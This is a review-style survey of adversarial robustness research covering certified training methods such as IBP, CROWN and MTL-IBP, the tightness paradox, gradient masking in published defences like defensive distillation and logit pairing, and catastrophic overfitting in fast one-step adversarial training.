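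SortNet eases the problem by sorting the values and taking a weighted sum of them. It has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, 40.39%, among the CIFAR-10 results that Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) collect in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. At 2/255, SortNet reaches only 56.94%, about eight points below the best ReLU network. De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that methods based on Lipschitz bounds are most effective under ℓ2 budgets.

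### The tightness paradox

A tighter bound stays closer to the true worst-case loss, so minimising it should give a better network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found the opposite. They trained the same networks with five relaxations and used the same relaxation for certification. To measure tightness, they took an ordinarily trained network, plotted the share of images that each relaxation certified against the budget, and computed the area under the curve:

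| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | House numbers, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to intervals | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ (Wong and Kolter's relaxation) | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
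| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | 23.4% | Out of memory |

The comparison between IBP and hBox is the most telling. hBox keeps exact formulas wherever a ReLU's input cannot change sign, and uses intervals elsewhere. It is strictly tighter, so for any fixed weights it certifies every image that IBP certifies. It follows that the best possible weights for hBox certify at least as many images as the best possible weights for IBP. Since training with hBox gave a worse result, Jovanović and colleagues concluded that gradient descent was finding worse weights. (The theorem compares the best weights for a given set of images, so it leaves open that hBox does better on the training images and generalises less well.)

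They trace the difficulty to two properties of the loss, the first of which is discontinuity. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and let a network compute ReLU(x + w) + 1, with w as its only weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1, and interval bounds give exactly this value. CROWN also gives 1 as long as w is zero or negative. Once w is positive, CROWN switches its lower line from 0 to x + w, and the bound becomes w. At w = 0.01 the bound is therefore 0.01, far looser than the interval bound, and the gradient does not show that decreasing w slightly would restore it to 1. The bounds of hBox also jump when a ReLU's input can no longer change sign.

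The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If all first-layer weights move a distance t along a fixed direction, the IBP bounds change piecewise linearly in t. The DeepZ and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials in t, because every slope u/(u − l) depends on the weights and later layers multiply these slopes. For a network with two ReLU layers of 100 units each, the degree of these polynomials could be as high as 60,000. Such a function may have many poor local optima where gradient descent can get stuck.

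This account explains why IBP performs best, but not how the other methods rank. CROWN-IBP without the shift has both defects, yet on CIFAR-10 it did better than hBox and DeepZ, which each have only one. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to fix the relaxations, but found that fixing one defect usually made another property worse. None of the modified versions outperformed IBP.

A further experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of discontinuity. It used a loosened version of IBP on MNIST, which widened each interval before every ReLU by 1.5 at both ends and gave a certified accuracy of 77.3%. In other versions, the amount of widening jumped between 0 and 1.5 as the bounds moved, making them strictly tighter but discontinuous. With few jumps, certified accuracy rose to 79.6%. With 300 times as many, it fell to 71.9%, and with 1,000 times as many, to 11.3%, about what a network gets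 by giving the same answer to every image. However, more jumps also meant steeper slopes between them, so gradients of the wrong size may have caused some of the drop.

Zhang and colleagues had offered a different explanation, that linear relaxations regularise the network too strongly. When they trained with Wong and Kolter's method and gradually raised ε, the weights in one layer stopped growing and then began to shrink, while the certified error rose. The two explanations are compatible, since a badly behaved loss could also shrink the weights.

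### Smoothing the loss

If discontinuity and sensitivity hold the tight relaxations back, removing both should let them outperform looser ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over randomly perturbed copies of those weights. They proved that the average is continuous and differentiable under mild conditions. In the example above, the average at w = 0.01 includes weights to the left of zero, where CROWN's bound is 1, so its gradient does give the direction back to them.

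Their first method estimates the gradient of the average without any backward pass. It draws 128 random disturbances, measures the loss with each one added to the weights and then subtracted from them, and moves in the directions that lowered it. A small three-layer network gave these certified accuracies (DeepPoly is mathematically the same relaxation as CROWN):

| Data and budget | IBP, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
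|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, the tight relaxation beats intervals in every row, but neither smoothed version matches ordinary IBP training at the two larger budgets. This is partly because 128 directions are far too few to describe a gradient over all the weights, which probably explains why smoothing lowered IBP's results by three to four points in every row. The smoothed runs also started from an adversarially trained network, so the two halves of the table are not strictly comparable.

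A second method, which needs less computation, averages the ordinary gradients at two perturbed copies of the weights. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation radius of 2/255, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%. MTL-IBP, one of the strongest interval-based methods, reached 53.81%. On a wider version of the network, the lead over MTL-IBP was three percentage points.

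These figures also weaken the paradox. Plain IBP certified only 45.36% on the five-layer network, almost eight points less than DeepPoly without smoothing. Averaging gradients also does not remove a jump, because the gradients on either side contain no information about it. Smoothing may therefore help the second method for some reason other than continuity.

The size of the budget seems to matter most. Jovanović and colleagues tested only large budgets. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched automatically over the settings of CROWN-IBP. They found that training at 2/255 benefits from keeping much of the weight on the linear bound until the end, whereas at 8/255 that weight has to fall almost to zero. A larger budget leaves more ReLUs whose inputs can change sign, and the linear relaxations become loose and erratic at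 these units.

### Warm-up and initialisation

Intervals create their own training problem because they are extremely wide at the start. Suppose each unit in a layer has 576 inputs, with weights of magnitude about 1/24 and random signs. For ordinary values, the signs mostly cancel, so the outputs stay at about the same scale as the inputs. The interval radii add up without cancelling, so each grows by a factor of 576/24, or 24. Even if every ReLU then halves the interval, six such layers widen it by a factor of about three million. A loss computed from such wide intervals contains almost no information about the image, and Zhang and colleagues report that training on it alone often diverges.

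Gowal and colleagues therefore began with ε = 0 and raised it slowly, while shifting weight from the clean loss to the bound. Early versions of this schedule took hundreds of epochs. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, shortened it by using much smaller initial network weights, chosen to keep the intervals from exploding from layer to layer. They also found that IBP training left too few ReLUs active. A dead unit, which always outputs zero, has an interval of zero width, so a loss that penalises wide intervals favours dead units, much as adversarial training does. They restored the balance between active and inactive ReLUs by adding a penalty during the warm-up and using batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's inputs across a batch.

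Nearly all later methods use these remedies. A typical CIFAR-10 schedule trains normally for one epoch, then raises ε to its final value over 80 epochs. Kaulen and colleagues found that even this is often too fast, and that IBP did better with a longer warm-up and more weight on the clean loss, a term that later work had dropped.

### Giving up the strict bound during training

The most successful methods since 2022 minimise a quantity that is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) proposed SABR, which uses PGD to find a damaging change within the budget, then propagates intervals from a small box around that point. The box is a fraction of the size of the full set of allowed changes, so the intervals are much narrower, but the true worst case may lie outside the box.

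MTL-IBP, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, mixes the two kinds of bound directly:

(1 − α) · L(attacked image) + α · L(interval bound)

At α = 0 the loss is that of adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is that of IBP. If the attack reaches a loss of 0.5 and the interval bound is 4, then α = 0.1 gives 0.85. The true worst-case loss lies between 0.5 and 4, so it may be above or below 0.85.

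The guarantee still holds because a separate verifier computes it after training. Like the exact method for very small networks, the verifier splits the problem by whether a ReLU's input is positive, but it computes linear bounds first and splits only where they are too loose. Its time limit is usually 1,000 seconds.

The results in *CTBENCH* show where the extra certificates come from. At 2/255, these are the accuracies of two networks with the same architecture:

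| Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

Attacks lower each network's accuracy by about 11 points. The verifier leaves more than three points undecided for MTL-IBP and almost none for IBP, but MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 11 points higher, and only correctly classified images can be certified. Training with intervals over the full budget forces the network to be so simple that it misclassifies many ordinary images. The hybrids constrain the network less and rely on the verifier to handle the harder proofs that result.

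Relaxing the loss too far can reduce certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues lowered the weight α step by step for a similar loss on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack kept rising, but certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply as the network became too complicated to verify.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The newest methods also learn from an adversarially trained network, called the teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains a certifiable network to reproduce the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, keeps the form of MTL-IBP, but on attacked images the network has to match the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean image. In the table, the results from Kaulen and colleagues are their retuned versions of older methods, at the setting with the highest certified accuracy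 they list:

| Method | Results from | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
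| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

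The field has made progress at 2/255, where the hybrids are about nine points ahead of IBP. Some of the apparent improvement in methods comes from careful tuning. Tuning alone raised CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy by almost four points and its clean accuracy by nearly nine.

At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly improved. AD-CERT leads IBP by 0.56 points, but the sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point, and repeated training runs differ by up to about the same amount. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that performance at larger budgets has stalled. Newer methods have raised clean accuracy at 8/255 by up to seven points, but it remains below the 91.27% that ordinary training gives the same architecture. The best network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget, though without certificates.

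All these figures are probably somewhat too high. Researchers in this area commonly choose their settings by looking at the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them on a held-out part of the training data instead, the results were almost always worse. (Some of the drop may come from training on fewer images.)

The newest methods are also hard to compare. When Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, compared with the published 64.60%. This difference is larger than any advantage claimed for one hybrid over another.

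Verification has become slow. Checking the best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took Kaulen and colleagues 1,311 hours, although cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced this to 208 hours and left the ranking unchanged. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) included a set of MTL-IBP networks as a challenge for verifiers, on the grounds that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for further progress.

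### Looseness or optimisation

At 8/255, tighter bounds during certification would barely raise these networks' certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP network of Mao and colleagues has 36.02% accuracy under attack and 35.41% certified accuracy, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.61 points. If loose bounds limit accuracy, they must do so during training, by steering the weights towards networks that are easy to bound but inaccurate.

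The task itself does not impose the limit either, since SortNet certifies almost five points more on the same images. Theoretical results are inconclusive. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites one proof that networks certified with intervals can approximate any continuous function, and another that interval certification has fundamental limits. The first proof does not establish how large such a network must be, or whether training would find it.

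A small experiment could separate the explanations. One would train a network with IBP and then evaluate the hBox loss on the training images at the same weights, where it cannot be higher than the IBP loss. If training with hBox from scratch ends at a higher hBox loss, the optimiser missed better weights. If it ends at a lower loss but fewer test images can be certified than with IBP training, the problem is generalisation. The same test would work for CROWN if one used the tighter of the CROWN and interval bounds for each image, because the combined bound would be at least as tight as IBP.

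The test that needs more compute is to train the standard seven-layer network at 8/255 with a tight relaxation and a smoothed loss, tuned as thoroughly as MTL-IBP. Balauca and colleagues considered DeepPoly too computationally demanding to run at this size, and they leave open whether discontinuity and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox. If the tight relaxation gave clearly higher certified accuracy, that would show that looseness had been the limit and that poor optimisation had hidden it. If certified accuracy stayed near 35% even though the optimiser reached a low loss on the training images, neither looseness nor poor optimisation would be enough to explain the result, and the architecture or the amount of data would become the most likely cause.

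## Defences whose robustness vanished under stronger attacks

Outside certified training, the evidence that a defence works is that an attack failed to find adversarial inputs. Often a similar attack also generated the training images. A low loss under that attack may then mean that the worst-case loss is low, or only that adversarial inputs still exist but have become hard to find.

In adversarial training, each weight update lowers the loss at the inputs the attack returns. It can do this by lowering the loss across the whole perturbation budget, or by changing the network so that the attack returns harmless inputs. Gradient masking means that adversarial inputs still exist but gradients no longer lead an attack to them.

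### Saturated outputs and jagged losses

Very large class scores can mask gradients. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a score of 4 and the wrong class a score of 0. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.018, and the gradient of the cross-entropy is large enough for an attack to follow. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the network's answers, so the same adversarial inputs still exist, but the probability of the wrong class drops to about 10^−174. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the computer stores the probability as zero, and the gradient is zero too.

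A jagged loss misleads a search in a different way. Suppose the loss along some direction is 50δ + 0.2·sin(1000δ). It rises by 1.3 as δ goes from 0 to 0.03, but the ripple makes the slope negative at about 44% of the points in between, so a search that follows the local gradient will often turn back or stop at a minor peak. Qin and colleagues measured this kind of jaggedness in networks trained against attacks of one or two steps.

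### Defensive distillation

The softmax function turns class scores into probabilities. The scores can first be divided by a number T, called the temperature, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network at a high temperature, then used its probabilities as labels to train another network of the same design at the same temperature. They set T back to 1 to classify new images.

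Papernot and colleagues reported attack success rates, not accuracies. The attack could change up to 112 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit, and it succeeded if the network gave a wrong class chosen in advance. Distillation lowered its success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10^30, which they took as a sign that the network had become smoother. For fixed scores, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They expected this effect to remain when the temperature was set back to T = 1, since the weights stay the same, but said that the point needed further analysis. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), Papernot and McDaniel added that the defence also resisted FGSM.

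Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a network trained at T = 100 learns scores about 100 times larger to make up for the division by T. In their replication on MNIST, the absolute scores for an image added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. At T = 1, such large scores saturate the softmax. Carlini and Wagner modified the original attack by dividing the scores by T again before computing gradients and making two other small changes. The modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time, changing 36 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, though they had tuned it for distilled ones.

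Carlini and Wagner then tried three new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). All three succeeded on every image, with no limit on the size of the change. They concluded that distillation adds almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, where the average ℓ∞ change needed to reach a chosen class rose only from 0.16 to 0.18. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 3.3 to 5.9 levels on the 8-bit scale. This is a real increase, although 5.9 is still within the usual budget of 8. FGSM kept failing on distilled networks even after the division by T, and they could not explain why.

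### Adversarial logit pairing

Logits are the class scores before the softmax. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and added a penalty on the squared difference between the scores for an image and for its attacked version:

loss on both images + λ‖z(x) − z(x + δ)‖²

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" added a penalty on the difference between the scores a network gives an image and those it gives the image's adversarial copy. It argued that ordinary adversarial training gives both images the same label but doesn't indicate that one is a copy of the other. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 16/255 per pixel, it reported a robust accuracy of 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for the same training on clean and adversarial images without the penalty. The attacks used in this test steered each image towards a chosen wrong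 class and took at most ten steps.

*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the released network with an attack of up to 1,000 steps. Under this attack, the network's accuracy was 0.6%, and it assigned the attacker's chosen class to 98.6% of images. The loss around some images was bumpier than in an ordinary network, and the attack took more steps to converge, but it still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result, though they said that the original 27.9% came from other networks, which they had not released. The retest therefore shows that the released network was not robust, but the original measurement remains unchecked.

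Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the training objective. The training attack pushes inputs towards a chosen wrong class instead of maximising the loss, so a network can learn to resist it while remaining vulnerable to other errors.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the method more widely, along with two cheaper variants from the same paper that need no attacked images. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of two random images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. The default attack used 10 or 40 steps from one random start. The strongest used 200 or 400 larger steps, with 10,000 starts on MNIST and 100 elsewhere:

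| Data and budget | Training | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| | Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% |
| | PGD training | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| | Adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| | PGD training | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | Adversarial logit pairing, released network | 31.8% | 3.6% |
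| | PGD training | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| | PGD training with logit pairing | 25.4% | 16.5% |

Evaluating the networks with the default attack gives the wrong ranking. Logit squeezing comes first on CIFAR-10, and the released network comes ahead of PGD training on Tiny ImageNet. Adversarial logit pairing kept a lead over PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it may provide some robustness. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the lead was real or due to a distorted loss surface that even their strongest attack could not fully search.

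### Overconfident text classifiers

The saturation problem returned in text classification. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, adapted an adversarial training method called DDi-AT from images to text, and tested it on a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Attacks on text replace words or alter letters, and choose among the possible edits by how much each lowers the network's confidence. DDi-AT seemed to make the network about three times as accurate under three of the four attacks:

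| Network | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Ordinary, with confidence raised artificially | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| DDi-AT | 39.18% | 56.54% | 61.07% | 66.73% |
| DDi-AT, attacked through a recalibrated copy | 31.80% | 18.36% | 23.08% | 22.89% |

The second row explains the third. Raina and colleagues divided the ordinary network's scores by a small temperature, which raises its confidence without changing any of its answers. The network is exactly as vulnerable as before, yet its accuracy under TextFooler tripled. The DDi-AT network had become similarly overconfident during training, with an average confidence of 99.97% on clean reviews. When nearly every edit leaves the confidence at almost 100%, an attack has no useful signal for choosing between edits.

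To remove the effect, they chose a temperature that calibrated the network's confidence on held-out reviews, searched for attacks on a copy rescaled with that temperature, and then tested the resulting texts on the original network. Most of the apparent gain in robustness disappeared under these attacks.

They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, a step in DDi-AT that rescales the gradient to the same length before every weight update. Updates normally shrink as the loss approaches zero, but normalisation prevents this, which is probably why training keeps pushing the confidence up. A network trained with normalisation but without any attacked text scored 47.22% under TextFooler, and 18.79% after recalibration. These results cover only the text version of the method and do not test its inventors' earlier findings for images.

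Training at a high temperature can also improve robustness when the result is checked properly. Training at T = 200, without distillation, raised recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 18.79% to 26.83% and lowered clean accuracy by one point.

### Surveys of published defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed, without proof, that they were robust to attackers with full access to the model. They found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random, or too small or large to use, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

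Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on adversarial CIFAR-10 images. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, and reduced its accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone does better. The weak attack used in training had missed adversarial inputs, so the network never learned to resist them.

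By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen such defences from leading conferences and found much lower accuracy than originally reported for every one. Existing techniques were enough once they matched the attack loss to each defence and ran the search for long enough.

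In the k-winners-take-all defence, each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps between small plateaus, and the gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0%. An attack that averaged gradients over a wider area around the image reduced this to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, adversarial training did worse with the defence than without it.

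Another of the thirteen defences trained the network with a loss based on distances to fixed points, one for each class, instead of cross-entropy. The highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200, much as in a distilled network. Rescaling the scores lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, but an attack aimed directly at the distances brought it below 0.5%. Tramèr and colleagues advise evaluators to reconsider the loss that the attack maximises whenever a defence changes the training loss.

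Croce and Hein's retest with AutoAttack, also in 2020, covered more models with less effort on each. As noted earlier, 13 of the 49 models lost more than ten points. Defenders of adversarial training can reply that its best-known example barely moved in the same tests. For CIFAR-10 at about 8/255:

| Defence | First reported | Retested |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
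| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 45.8% | 44.04% |

Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for PGD training in 2018, and the lower figure comes from AutoAttack. In tests by Mosbach and colleagues at the larger budget of 16/255, PGD-trained networks lost about nine points on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, more than half of their apparent robustness on CIFAR-10. A low loss under a training attack of several steps is thus a fairly good guide to the worst case at 8/255, as far as later attacks have shown, but a poorer one at 16/255.

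### What the standard checks can miss

Athalye and colleagues listed several warning signs of gradient masking, and researchers still check for them in most evaluations. For example, if a one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps, the longer search must be getting stuck. But when saturated outputs reduce the gradient to zero, both attacks fail, so comparing them does not detect the masking.

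Attacks without access to the gradients should do worse than attacks with it. Checking this would have exposed thermometer encoding, since adversarial images made for another network lowered its accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% measured with full access. According to Tramèr and colleagues, however, even the best transferred images usually succeed less than half of the time, so they cannot disprove a claimed accuracy below roughly 50%. SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope by comparing losses at random nearby points, left the logit-squeezing network on MNIST with 54.1% accuracy. That is low enough to cast doubt on the 70.6% measured under default PGD, but far above the 5.0% under the strongest attack. The overconfident text classifiers also misled attacks that use only the predicted probabilities.

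A robust network can also fail this check. Square Attack does better than gradient attacks on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, yet the network's accuracy under attack stays above 88%.

Accuracy should also fall to zero as the budget grows. The defence based on error-correcting codes still had nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same grey. Its inventors had cited the falling curve as evidence against masking, but it should have fallen much further. Even a curve that reaches zero is only weak evidence against masking, because an attack may succeed at a large budget and still miss adversarial examples at 8/255.

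If random sampling of 100,000 or more points finds adversarial inputs where a gradient attack finds none, something is wrong with the gradient attack. We can conclude little if random sampling also finds none, because the effects of random changes to thousands of pixel values mostly cancel out.

Longer searches and more restarts catch many failures, but it is hard to know when to stop. For logit squeezing on MNIST, more and larger steps lowered the accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and reaching 5.0% took 10,000 restarts. Rescaling the scores, or using an attack loss that ignores their scale, fixes saturation but not a jagged loss.

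### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Gradient masking can arise without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-reading networks that became so confident after training that their gradients rounded to zero. Changing the attack's loss to one based on score differences solved the problem.

Some recent evaluations conclude too much from passing a check for gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares SPSA with PGD on models that classify an input by its similarity to training examples. SPSA was stronger on one type of model, which is good evidence that its gradients were masked. SPSA was weaker on the others, and the paper treats this as confirmation that their gradients are sound. But each SPSA gradient estimate used only 16 random samples, whereas Mosbach and colleagues used 8,192 on MNIST. With so few samples, SPSA would probably be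 weaker than PGD even if there were some masking.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* varies the number of PGD steps from 1 to 200 and the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 64/255, and accuracy falls as expected. These are essentially the same checks used in 2018, and they can miss the same problems.

Retests of purification, which cleans an image before classifying it, have given mixed results. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one compression-based method did well against attacks that used its own gradients but collapsed under attacks that used substitute gradients. Another held up under both, although at a perturbation limit of 16/255 the substitute gradients sometimes worked better than the true ones. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites work showing that evaluators had computed incorrect gradients for purifiers based on diffusion models.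 It also cites a finding that TRADES, an adversarial training method, can mask gradients under some settings and so look more robust than it is. The review found no single procedure that handles masking in every kind of system.

Tramèr and colleagues had argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence fails for its own reasons. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested this with an AI agent that worked through the stages a human evaluator would follow. The agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as clean exercises, but only 9 of 51 in the code that researchers had originally released. Earlier general-purpose coding agents had broken none. AI agents have become far more capable since that test in March 2025, so they could probably now break many more of the 51.

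## Why training against a one-step attack can collapse

The attack used to train thermometer encoding missed adversarial inputs, and the fastest attack, a single FGSM step, is the most likely to miss them. But if one step were enough to solve the inner problem, adversarial training would take only about twice as much computation as ordinary training, instead of up to eight times as much with seven-step PGD.

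### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a large ImageNet classifier with a one-step attack applied to half of the images in each batch. When they used FGSM as the attack, the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but 88.7% of FGSM images at 8/255, so the attack had made the images easier to classify.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" attributes the problem to label leaking. FGSM computes the gradient using the true label, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that label, and a network can learn to recognise the pattern instead of the object. The problem disappeared with attacks that push an image towards the class the network considers least likely, which do not need the true label. The resulting network scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones.

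*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack has no access to the true labels, which counts against this explanation. The paper instead proposes that, after one-step training, the loss may curve so much that a step along the gradient lowers it.

Avoiding the leak did not make the networks robust. Under an iterative version of the least-likely-class attack at 8/255, Kurakin and colleagues' network scored 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended one. They noticed that training at a fixed ε gave robustness only at that ε, so they drew a new ε at random for each image.

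### A random start

One-step training had a poor reputation until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made it work with a small change. Like PGD, their attack starts with a random shift within the budget and cuts back the total change if it exceeds the budget, but it takes only one step. For a budget of 8 levels, the step is 10. If the random shift takes a value from 100 to 97 and the gradient is positive, the step raises it to 107, which is within the limit of 108.

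They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several versions of the attack and tested them with 50-step PGD from 10 random starts:

| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 levels, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8 levels, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10 levels, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16 levels, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
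| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues described their one-step method as equal to PGD training. It matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but PGD training on a similarly accelerated schedule scored 4.6 points higher. One-step training can still produce real robustness. On a handwritten-digit network small enough for an exact solver, Wong and colleagues proved 96.8% accuracy at ε = 0.1 after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

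### What happens in a collapse

The zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked it during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For about 22 epochs, the loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had learned to defeat the training attack without becoming robust, which is a form of gradient masking.

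A random start can delay the collapse but does not rule it out. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from epoch 20 to 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but that accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. Two-step PGD training also collapsed, but only at larger budgets. On ImageNet, even plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 and 4/255.

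Researchers can stop training before robustness collapses by testing a batch with a short PGD attack after every epoch. With plain FGSM training, stopping this way gave a network with 38.86% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because it had not finished learning.

### Why noise helps

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helps by making the attacks more varied. Without it, FGSM changes nearly every value by exactly +8 or −8 levels, so the network may learn to resist only changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD and then pushing every change out to +8 or −8. Training on these images gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so a lack of intermediate values does not cause the collapse.

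They argued that the random start helps because it makes the change smaller. The shift and the step partly cancel when they point in opposite directions, and the limit of 8 levels caps their sum when they agree. With a step of 10 levels, the typical size of the final change is about 7.1 levels per value. The linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate for smaller changes, which stay closer to the image. If this is right, a step of 7 levels with no random start should work equally well. With early stopping, that step gave 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for a step of 8 levels with no random start.

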